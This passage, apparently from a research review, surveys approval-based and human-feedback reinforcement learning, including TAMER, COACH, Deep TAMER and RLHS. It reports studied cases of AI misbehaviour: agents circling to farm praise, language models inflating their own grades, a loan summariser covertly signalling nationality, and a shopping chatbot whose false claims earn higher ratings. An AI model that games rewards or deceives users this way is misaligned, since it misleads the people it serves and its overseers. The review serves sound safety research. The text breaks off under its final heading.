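Each approval agent trained for roughly 100 million steps and received a score at each one. At one score per second, a person replacing the Q-network would need about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. This is far more than the minimum, because Uesato and colleagues wanted to see how the agents behaved at the end of training and did not try to reduce the amount of feedback. They cite approval-based methods from 2018 and 2019 that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human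 feedback. They also suggest having people approve larger actions, such as a robot's destination rather than its motor commands, because people would find this more natural.

The overseer also has to judge actions that the agent never carries out. Suppose the office assistant emails the client the unchecked price and asks the overseer to score checking with the supplier instead. The overseer may see the client's reaction to the email, but not how long the supplier would have taken to answer or whether the price had changed.

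Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use records of past treatment to estimate how a different treatment policy would have performed. They can ask clinicians to annotate each record with what would have happened under the treatments the patient did not get. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) warns that such annotations can be "difficult if not impossible to obtain", because the clinician has to predict the result of a whole sequence of hypothetical treatments. The annotations are also biased if clinicians assume the patient would have received the usual care afterwards, when the new policy would have done something else. The paper proposes estimating this bias with a model built from the records and subtracting it, but the correction is only as accurate as the model.

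Covering every alternative also takes a lot of annotations. With five possible treatments, each decision has four alternatives, so clinicians would have to supply 80,000 annotations for 1,000 patients with 20 decisions each. *CANDOR* (2024), which works on the same problem, assumes that many annotations will be missing because they are so expensive to obtain. Decoupled approval needs only one score per step, but each score still requires the same kind of guess.

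A simulation can show overseers some of what they would otherwise have to imagine. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested this with paid contractors on an apple-collecting task in which the reward again depended on movable blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the simulated world, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of movements. People spent another 10 hours scoring short video clips, generated by the network, of behaviour that had never taken place. The resulting agent was the only one in the study that could do the task with the blocks present, while the standard agent mostly moved the blocks.

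This is good evidence that people can usefully score behaviour that an agent hasn't carried out, provided they can watch it, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee consequences. The contractors followed a simple rule, giving higher scores as the agent approached an apple and negative scores when it was near a block. The agent did the planning itself, by comparing predicted sequences of 100 steps. Rahtz and colleagues also assumed that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one, but doubt that this will hold for tampering by more capable systems.

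Uesato and colleagues point out one advantage of approval over imitation, in which an agent copies a demonstrator. Standard imitation training doesn't distinguish important choices from trivial ones, but an overseer who gives approval can score options far apart when a choice matters and almost equally when it doesn't. In the email example, the two options differ by 2.3, while two ways of signing off might differ by 0.01. An agent that can't learn every choice perfectly will then concentrate on the first choice. This requires the overseer to know how much each decision matters as well as which option is better.

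The simulated approver supplied these gaps automatically. Uesato and colleagues leave the question of how to obtain accurate approval in practice to future work.

### Later tests with people and language models

Researchers have since tried parts of decoupled approval with people and with language models, but none of the closest follow-up experiments replaces the Q-network with a human overseer.

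Uesato moved on to language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Process-based feedback scores the steps of a piece of work, while outcome-based feedback scores the result. The paper calls decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", but its experiment did not use decoupling. Annotators read solutions that a model had written and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer, so the annotators had to think slightly ahead. Even for these word problems, the researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or flagged a problem as ambiguous.

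They then trained one model on scores learned from the human labels, and another on scores learned only from whether final answers were correct. The two performed about equally. Among solutions with a correct answer, 3.8% of the first model's and 3.4% of the second's contained faulty reasoning. The paper cautions that mathematics is unusual because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. By contrast, an assistant that manipulates its user may well get a better rating for it.

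*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested what happens when a model controls its own score. Two small language models did a task and then graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward, one model's grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality was about 0.05. With an external score as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. When the models still graded themselves but the reward ignored the grades, the gap between grade and quality on summaries fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward helped, but the external score came from an automatic comparison with reference summaries, so the experiment, like DeepMind's, had a ready-made source of accurate feedback.

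Farquhar and colleagues tested a method of computing approval that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. One language model summarised a loan application, and a second, frozen model decided on the loan. The reward from that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the second model never changed, the first could not coordinate with its own future behaviour. It still learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on the hint, although the designers did not want nationality to count. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what happens after it. By that standard, running the task to the end and scoring the result can't replace the overseer's foresight.

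## People training agents by hand: how far ahead their feedback looks

People were training agents with a pair of buttons twelve years before DeepMind tested decoupled approval on a simulated approver. Their button presses can show whether people consider an action's later consequences when they give feedback on it. Most of the evidence comes from Knox and Stone's TAMER and its successors. The main experiments date from 2009 to 2017 and use mazes and simple games, where a person can see the whole task at once.

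### Sharing credit for a late signal

A trainer needs a moment to see what the agent did, judge it and press a key. In Tetris the delay hardly matters, because the agent places less than one piece per second. It matters more in mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. There the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it takes several more actions before the feedback arrives.

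Knox and Stone divide each signal among the recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the trainer meant each one. For mountain car, they assumed a delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because people can't react that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent learns nothing when the trainer doesn't press a key, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

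This correction covers only reaction time. A signal can't affect an action that ended more than 0.6 seconds earlier, so when a TAMER agent learns to do something that pays off later, the trainer must have anticipated the benefit. The mountain car task tests this because the car has to back away from its goal to build up speed. A trainer who rewarded only movement towards the goal would punish the run-up. Nineteen people trained agents for this task, and in the first five attempts their agents reached the top faster on average than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

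In Tetris, agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Programs that search for a good policy without human help need hundreds of games before they improve at all, but they end up clearing hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers therefore thought they had nothing left to teach when the agent was still far below the best known play, though the agent's simple model of its trainer may explain part of that gap.

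### Praise that adds up

TAMER uses a discount factor of 0. A designer might instead treat the button presses as ordinary rewards and have the agent maximise their sum. Knox and Stone (2014) explain why this can go badly wrong in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

People training agents give more praise than blame. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent was at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from their earlier Tetris and mountain car studies and found that 45 gave more praise than blame and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise.

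Suppose a robot can walk around a ring of four squares, A, B, C and D, and the goal lies next to D. The trainer gives +1 for each step from A to B, B to C and C to D, and +1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode. If the robot turns from D back to A, the trainer gives −1. One full circuit therefore earns 3 − 1 = 2. At D, the robot has these options:

| Discount factor | Value of entering the goal | Value of turning back and circling forever |
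|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

At discount factors of 0.9 and above, the robot never enters the goal, because doing so would end the praise. Instead, it repeats a loop that earns net praise, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. A bigger reward for reaching the goal helps at 0.9, but no finite reward is big enough at 1. To prevent the loop, the trainer would have to punish the wrong turn more than three times as hard as they praise each right step. Knox and Stone suspect that people would find it very unnatural to keep every possible loop from earning net praise.

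Every signal from the trainer in this example correctly marks a step as right or wrong, and an agent that considers only the next signal walks straight to the goal.

### Varying the discount factor

Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who had trained agents on human signals had discounted the future more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, where discount factors below 0.9 are rare. Other projects had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One had used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a signal one second away counted for only 0.13 of its full value. Nobody had pointed out or explained the pattern.

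*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) first tested the explanation, using the stored signals of the 19 mountain car trainers. Knox and Stone built a fixed model of each trainer's signals and let an agent learn from it for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. At 0.99, 18 did. Yet under every model, the agent received more predicted praise per attempt at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were repeating a loop of movements.

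These trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and may have adapted their signals to suit. A second experiment avoided that problem by having each trainer teach a live agent that already used the discount factor under test. Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, at 0.8 seconds each. The agent used an algorithm that they later named VI-TAMER. Like TAMER, it learns to predict the trainer's signals, but it then treats the predictions as rewards and recalculates the long-run value of every square about 40 times per step. This keeps the agent close to the best possible plan for the signals received so far, so poor planning can't explain a failure.

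Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone plotted the success rates without listing them, but only one set of counts fits their significance tests. In that set, all ten trainers succeeded fully at a discount factor of 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9, and one of seven at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

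Of the 42 models produced from the trainers' signals, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, a loop with net praise. Even among trainers who mostly gave blame, half produced such a model. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working. One, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more blame than praise, whereas all ten trainers at 0 did the opposite.

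### Foresight, or a problem with the sum

Agents in the maze do best at a discount factor of 0, but positive circuits would make them do worse at higher values even if the human feedback took no account of future consequences. The result therefore doesn't show that the feedback already includes those consequences and that a higher discount factor counts them twice.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone separated the two explanations by changing what happens at the goal. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and the episode continued, so signals from the next trip counted towards the value of the previous one. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, so a general excess of praise should do no harm. In the ring example, a robot that enters the goal from D and restarts at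 A receives +1 on every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, while circling is still worth about 49.

In the task without end, success no longer declined as the discount factor rose to 0.99. At 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers succeeded fully, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9, and the success rates at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did not differ significantly. At 1, only 12 of 23 did, as Knox and Stone had expected, because an undiscounted sum makes little sense when a task never ends. High discount factors had therefore failed in the first maze mainly because the praise stopped at the goal, so that failure is not evidence that the trainers' feedback already took later consequences into account.

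The success of the agents that didn't look ahead themselves is better evidence that their trainers did. A 19-step route on such a small map has to wind around walls, so some of the right steps lead away from the water. An agent with a discount factor of 0 takes those steps only if its trainer approves of them, and most of these trainers did. This foresight was easy because the trainers could see the whole map, every move worked as expected, and the full route took about 15 seconds. They could judge each step right or wrong by reading the map, without estimating how much it was worth.

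In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two models of how teachers expect a learner to use feedback. In one, the teacher expects the learner to maximise its total reward. In the other, the teacher expects it to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on the action. People trained a virtual animal in two experiments, first by judging isolated actions and then as it learned over time, and both experiments favoured the second model. A later article states this conclusion in its title, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The finding supports treating feedback as a judgment of the action, as approval-based training does, though that judgment can still be wrong about the action's consequences.

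The 2013 study also tested what the agents had learned beyond the route. Knox and Stone blocked the best path two squares from the goal for the agents that had succeeded fully. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. They also started the agents from each of ten different squares off the best route. At 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten squares. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often, although they may also have had less experience of those squares.

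The agents with a discount factor of 0 had learned their trainers' route but not its goal, so they would have needed new feedback after any change in the maze. The agents that found a detour were following a plan that no trainer had approved. Finding such plans is useful in a maze, but approval-based training gives up that ability for the sake of safety.

Looking ahead also worked only under favourable conditions. VI-TAMER updates every square on the map, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone replaced it with a planner that focused on squares near the robot, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because it made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, whose value started at 0. When they added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, trainers with full planning still did significantly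 better when the task continued than when it ended.

In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone also gave the stored mountain car signals to agents in a version of the task that never ended. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards but remained poor above 0.9. Knox and Stone attribute the poor performance to the agent's local planning, but double counting could also explain it, since the trainers had given those signals to agents that considered only the next signal. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. For practical applications, they recommend learning from the immediate signal alone, and they leave longer-sighted learning to research.

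### Bowling, and feedback that waits for the pins

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), the Bowling method that Uesato and colleagues cite, replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that could learn from the pixels of a video game. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, and a session produced around 1,000 signals. Every agent ended up playing at least as well as its trainer, and six of the nine played better. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

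However, the trainers may not have needed much foresight, because they gave much of their feedback in hindsight. They tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result.

To allow for this, Warnell and colleagues spread the credit for each signal evenly over the actions of roughly the previous four seconds, so just over half of it went to actions taken 2 to 4 seconds earlier. The agents learned less well with a delay curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which puts less than 1% of the credit in that window. The even spread made the throw easier to credit by letting its outcome affect the score. This is harmless in bowling, because knocking down pins is what the trainer wants. But the discount factor is still 0, so a designer who checks only that number would miss that outcomes affect the scores.

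The experiment is good evidence that people can teach an agent to outperform them at a task, as long as they can recognise a good result. It did not test whether they could have scored the throws equally well before the ball reached the pins. In 2009, Knox and Stone had already listed tasks with delayed results as a problem for future work.

### Recent work with robots and software agents

Later researchers have looked for feedback that is quicker or less tiring to give. Earlier researchers using TAMER had found that people give plenty of feedback at first and very little later. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) therefore recorded the faces of 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, as they trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. They then trained a model to predict the visitors' key-press feedback from their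 expressions. In a simulation, an agent could learn from those predictions alone.

Brain signals are faster still. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review by Poole and Lee (2021), reports that when a person sees a mistake, scalp electrodes can pick up a characteristic response, with a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used feedback decoded from brain recordings in training, with a weight of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. The highest weight gave the best final performance. Such signals could make it much easier to work out which action a person is reacting to. But half a second leaves no time to think through consequences, so the method can catch only mistakes that a person recognises on sight.

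Other recent methods don't rely only on the person's foresight. In GUIDE, an earlier method that *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes, a person watches an agent and scores it continuously, and training combines those scores with a reward at the end of the task. After the person leaves, a model trained on their scores takes over the scoring. A good result can't show that the person looked far enough ahead when scoring, because the agent also learned from the final reward.

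*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines the effort of giving feedback when people work alongside robots. Simple good-or-bad ratings are quick to give, but each carries little information, so a robot needs more of them. The experiment compares ratings that the system requests with ratings that people volunteer, looking at how much effort they take and how well the robot learns.

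*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people can always judge single steps. Its participants rated video clips of two simulated machines, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopping robot. The researchers allowed clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few for people to assess the behaviour, while much longer clips tend to make it harder for an algorithm to learn from the ratings. They then trained a reward model on the ratings, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned which movements earned a high score from that model. A rater who can't assess a hopping robot from 50 steps has little chance of judging each step accurately, so approval would have to apply to larger actions made up of many steps.

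## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

To score an action by its consequences, an overseer has to assume something about what the agent will do next. Picture a robot at a fork. The narrow path is worth 10 if the robot walks it perfectly and −20 if it slips, while the safe path is worth 5. Q∗ assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step on, so it ranks the narrow path first. But a robot that slips 40% of the time gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from that path, and should keep to the safe one until it slips less than one time in six. (These slips are mistakes that the robot could learn to avoid. If ice made even the best walker slip 40% of the time, Q∗ would be −2 as well.)

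This is why Uesato and colleagues would ideally have approval follow the current policy's Q-values, written Qπ. Agents go on making errors even when the feedback is perfect, so training should concentrate on the errors that cost this particular agent the most. The mathematics of policy gradients points the same way. The direction of change that raises the true return fastest is

Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Qπ(s, a)

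where the sums run over states and actions, and d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. If the scores equal Qπ, a myopic learner that follows them also moves towards a higher true return. Scores equal to Q∗ can push it the other way, as they push the clumsy robot onto the narrow path.

The narrow path should score −2 today but 5.5 once the robot slips only 15% of the time. Uesato and colleagues doubt that people would naturally keep revising their scores like this, and they leave open how much the difference between Q∗ and Qπ matters. Feedback based on the current policy may also stop the robot from improving. If it always takes the safe path, it gets no practice on the narrow one, so it may keep earning 5 forever when it could have learned to earn 10.

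### The same step, praised and scolded

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. People on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green, "alright" dogs took a detour around it, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants knew which kind of dog they had. They scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to treats.

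The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. It behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour, so all the participants scored the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Expected score if people report the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

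People praised the step when it was an improvement and scolded it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but the feedback matches the advantage only loosely. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no worse than its average, yet it got a clearly negative score. The participants seem to have compared the step partly with the dog's past behaviour and partly with the route they wanted.

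The study also doesn't address the problem at the fork. An advantage is the difference Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), where Vπ(s) is the policy's average value in that state. The dog experiment varied the learner's usual behaviour, which changes the baseline Vπ. That baseline is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect their order. A rater can adjust the baseline and still assume that the robot will walk perfectly from now on. The rater then gives the narrow path 10 − Vπ and the safe path 5 − Vπ, which is the wrong order for a robot that slips.

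### Praise as a message

Whether people take the learner's later mistakes into account depends partly on what they mean by their praise. Ho and colleagues had concluded that people use praise as a message about an action and not as an incentive, and they described the evidence in full in 2019. They looked for loops in which the learner gets more praise than criticism. A teacher who offers incentives should avoid such loops, but they don't matter to a teacher who is sending messages.

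In the first experiment, people scored 24 virtual dogs, each taking a single step on a map of nine squares. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop with net praise, even when judged by which mixtures of praise and punishment they themselves said a dog would enjoy. Changing the labels on the scale made no difference. Such a loop appeared for 36 of 40 people when the feedback was purely physical, such as shocks and biscuits, and for 35 of 40 when it was purely verbal.

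Ho and colleagues then had 540 people teach learners that responded to the scores. Some learners maximised total praise, and others treated each score as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went into the house. The first kind walked back and forth collecting praise, and their teachers did not praise them less in response. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child. Designers therefore can't count on overseers to adapt their scoring to the learning algorithm.

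The messages were not always accurate. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants mostly marked steps as right or wrong, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. A myopic agent trained on such scores would have little reason to walk forwards instead of backwards. Most of these 16 had beforehand correctly described the goal as reaching the house, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest. That plan is sensible if the teacher intends to change the scores later, but at any one moment the scores don't meet the accuracy assumption, even on a map of nine squares.

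People notice how good a learner is. When a scripted dog improved from day to day, participants' ratings of its ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44). *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy.

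The participants also praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but the decrease was less than the advantage would require. After seven days of perfect performance, the advantage of a correct step is zero, yet people still rated the step about 0.4 on a scale that ended at 1.

An overseer who can judge ability this well has part of the knowledge needed to estimate Qπ, since the value of the narrow path depends on how often the robot slips. It is uncertain whether people would use that knowledge, because in these experiments the best first step never depended on the learner's later mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by telling raters that the robot slips 40% of the time and asking which path they approve of.

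### Learning from scores that go stale

When scores depend on the learner's current behaviour, an algorithm that remembers old scores can choose badly. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and at first always chooses the worst. A trainer who reports advantages gives the middle action +5 and the best action +10. As the agent comes to choose the best action consistently, that action's advantage shrinks to 0 and the middle action's falls to −5. But an agent that learns to predict scores, as TAMER does, may still predict +5 for the middle action, and switch to it because the best action now scores 0.

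MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. It treats each score f as an estimate of the advantage under the current policy and changes the policy's parameters by

α f ∇log π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the change. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves the policy alone. COACH doesn't store a prediction of the trainer's scores, so there is nothing to go stale. If the scores equal Qπ or the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The trainer can't see the policy, though, and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

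DA-PG uses the same update, except that the score is for a separately drawn action. DA-QL keeps a running estimate of each action's approval, so outdated scores could be a problem for it, as they are for TAMER. The DeepMind experiments could not have revealed this problem, because their simulated approver never changed its standards.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed this problem on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it drove off, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and so lowered the predicted score for staying. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only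 the three simpler ones. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the results show what a skilled user can do with COACH but are weak evidence about ordinary overseers.

One of the five behaviours also used feedback given after the fact. The trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed a button worth +4 that spread credit over a long history of actions. At the settings used, an action from a minute earlier still received about 83% of the credit. This is a convenient way to teach, but it lets outcomes affect the scores, as the even spread of credit did in Bowling.

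In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the designer doesn't know which of three kinds of feedback a trainer will give: the reward for the current step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, or the advantage. The original COACH can fail with the first two because it ignores the discount factor, γ. For example, if an agent can get a reward of 10 now, or 4 now and 10 a step later, it should choose the second option only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH always chooses it. Their corrected version, E-COACH, gives less weight to later steps, and they proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

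They then compared algorithms in a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs of 150 attempts each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with every kind of feedback. TAMER did well when the feedback marked actions as right or wrong, but had difficulty with advantages. It did poorly with rewards, as expected, because it looks only one step ahead. The result for advantages is less certain. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER did well with them in experiments from the COACH research, and argue that it should succeed if it can keep up with the changing scores. The comparison also assumes consistent feedback of each kind, which human trainers may not provide.

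Later surveys have accepted that feedback depends on the learner. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as one way feedback depends on context, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to any training signal defined relative to the learner's competence. New evidence is harder to find, and the closest is *Pref-GUIDE*'s reanalysis of live scores from 50 people. In two of its three games, the same person gave similar behaviour very different scores, which the paper attributes to rising expectations. Tiredness or inattention could produce a similar pattern. As a remedy, the paper compares only scores given within the same five seconds. If a person's standards drift slowly, the drift largely cancels in these comparisons, whichever of these explanations is right.

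### When adding up approval does no harm

E-COACH passes later feedback back to earlier actions, so it is not myopic. This would count future rewards twice if the feedback were Q-values. With advantages, the later feedback adds only noise, because the advantages of the actions a policy takes in any state average to zero.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for systems that learn from comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. The paper examines what happens if people instead judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. The regret of a single action is V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), where V∗(s) is the value of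 the best action in state s. The optimal advantage is the negative of this regret, so an algorithm designed to learn rewards learns optimal advantages from these preferences instead.

Adding up optimal advantages is harmless if they are learned exactly. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that adds them up can do no better than take the best action every time, whatever the discount factor. In the email example, adding up Q-values led the assistant to check the price twice. With optimal advantages, gathering facts and sending the checked price each score 0, and the needless second check scores −1.5. Checking once and then sending totals 0, while checking twice totals 0.9 × −1.5 = −1.35, which is exactly how much the second check reduces the true return.

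Comparisons between equally long clips don't show where zero is on the score scale, because adding the same constant to every step raises both totals equally. If the learned scores are all 2 too high, sending the checked price gets 2 and checking again gets 0.5. A myopic agent still sends the email. An agent that adds up scores at γ = 0.9 never sends it, because checking forever gets 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which is more than the 2 for sending. If the scores are all 3 too low, the same agent sends the unchecked price straight away, because ending the task sooner gives a higher total (−5.3, against −5.7 for checking first).

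Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences. Adding up the scores and taking the action with the highest score led to different performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the total score of the best available loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding some zero-reward steps after the end of each task moved the learned scores closer to the right zero point but did not fully correct them. Knox and colleagues consider it simpler and better to take the action with the highest learned score, which is myopic optimisation.

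This gives another way to interpret how companies have fine-tuned chat models such as ChatGPT. Raters compare single replies, and training then maximises each reply's score while ignoring later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This neglects the rest of the conversation if the raters' scores are rewards for the present turn, but it is correct if they are advantages. In the second case, such fine-tuning is already a kind of approval-based training, and it depends on raters being able to foresee where a reply will lead, which Knox and colleagues didn't test.

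### What people's comparisons measure

The case for regret rests mainly on a 2022 study by Knox and others, which found that regret predicted people's choices between clips better than summed reward did. In a task that deducts 1 point per step, two clips of two steps both total −2, but one may head for the goal while the other heads away from it. Most people would prefer the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore avoids using summed reward to simulate human choices between short clips. It compares whole runs instead, because regret and summed reward predict the same choices between runs with the same start and end in a task without chance events.

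The finding is evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but regret also assumes that they know what the best possible behaviour would achieve. *SP3O* (2026) objects to this assumption and proposes a model between summed reward and regret, in which people extrapolate from what they have seen. Regret has another drawback when the agent is clumsy, because it relies on Q∗, which assumes that every later action will be optimal. A rater who judges by regret will therefore prefer a clip in which the robot starts along the narrow path, as long as the clip ends before the robot slips.

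Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge. Their participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes. Showing participants each route's regret or summed reward made their choices follow that number more closely. This method is no use in practice, because a designer who could compute regret wouldn't need the raters. Teaching people to work out the numbers themselves, with ten people in each group, had the same effect. An algorithm that assumed people judge by regret learned near-optimal behaviour more often from people trained in regret than from untrained people. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings.

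People's judgements therefore depend on how a designer asks for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat these judgements as survey answers, and cite earlier findings that annotators change their judgements when they believe the answers will train a system. An overseer in approval-based training always expects their approval to be used this way.

Training people to judge by regret did not transfer well to a new game. After learning the method in the delivery game, people compared routes in a game with a spaceship, and their choices fitted regret no better than those of untrained people. Training in summed reward did carry over. The researchers suspect that learning about regret and then about a second game tired the participants out. If the problem is more general, it is serious for approval-based training, because designers need raters to show foresight in tasks where the right answers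 are unknown, but can test for it only in tasks where they know the answers.

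## Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome is known

A purchase is a convenient test of foresight because a customer can rate the advice immediately and find out minutes later how good it was. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an online shop that offers three products, such as three televisions, to a customer who needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. A chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, but some features are left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys something or leaves, rates the service, and only then learns whether the product meets the need.

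Liang and colleagues measure the result by its true utility, which corresponds to the true return. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. For example, if the shopper needs 8K and the only televisions with it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

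### How a false answer earns a better rating

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "none of these televisions has 8K", and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility that a customer in state of mind z can expect if s is true. Liang and colleagues define two values that differ only in whose probabilities they use:

foresight value = Σ b(s|z) × U(s, z)

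hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s|z) is the probability the customer assigns to s after talking to the chatbot. P(s) is the probability assigned by a world model, a program that predicts outcomes. The designer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so that nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects P. The conversation still affects U, because it influences what the customer buys. The hindsight value is therefore lower when the customer makes a bad purchase on the chatbot's recommendation.

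Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the expected and real utility are both 0. If it claims that one of them does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the expected utility of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the real utility is −1. The false answer therefore rates higher than the honest one in foresight but lower in hindsight. In general, a customer who believes the claim with probability q expects a utility of 2q − 1, so the false answer rates higher in foresight whenever q is above 1/2. The chatbot can raise q by sounding sure.

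### Ratings rise while utility falls

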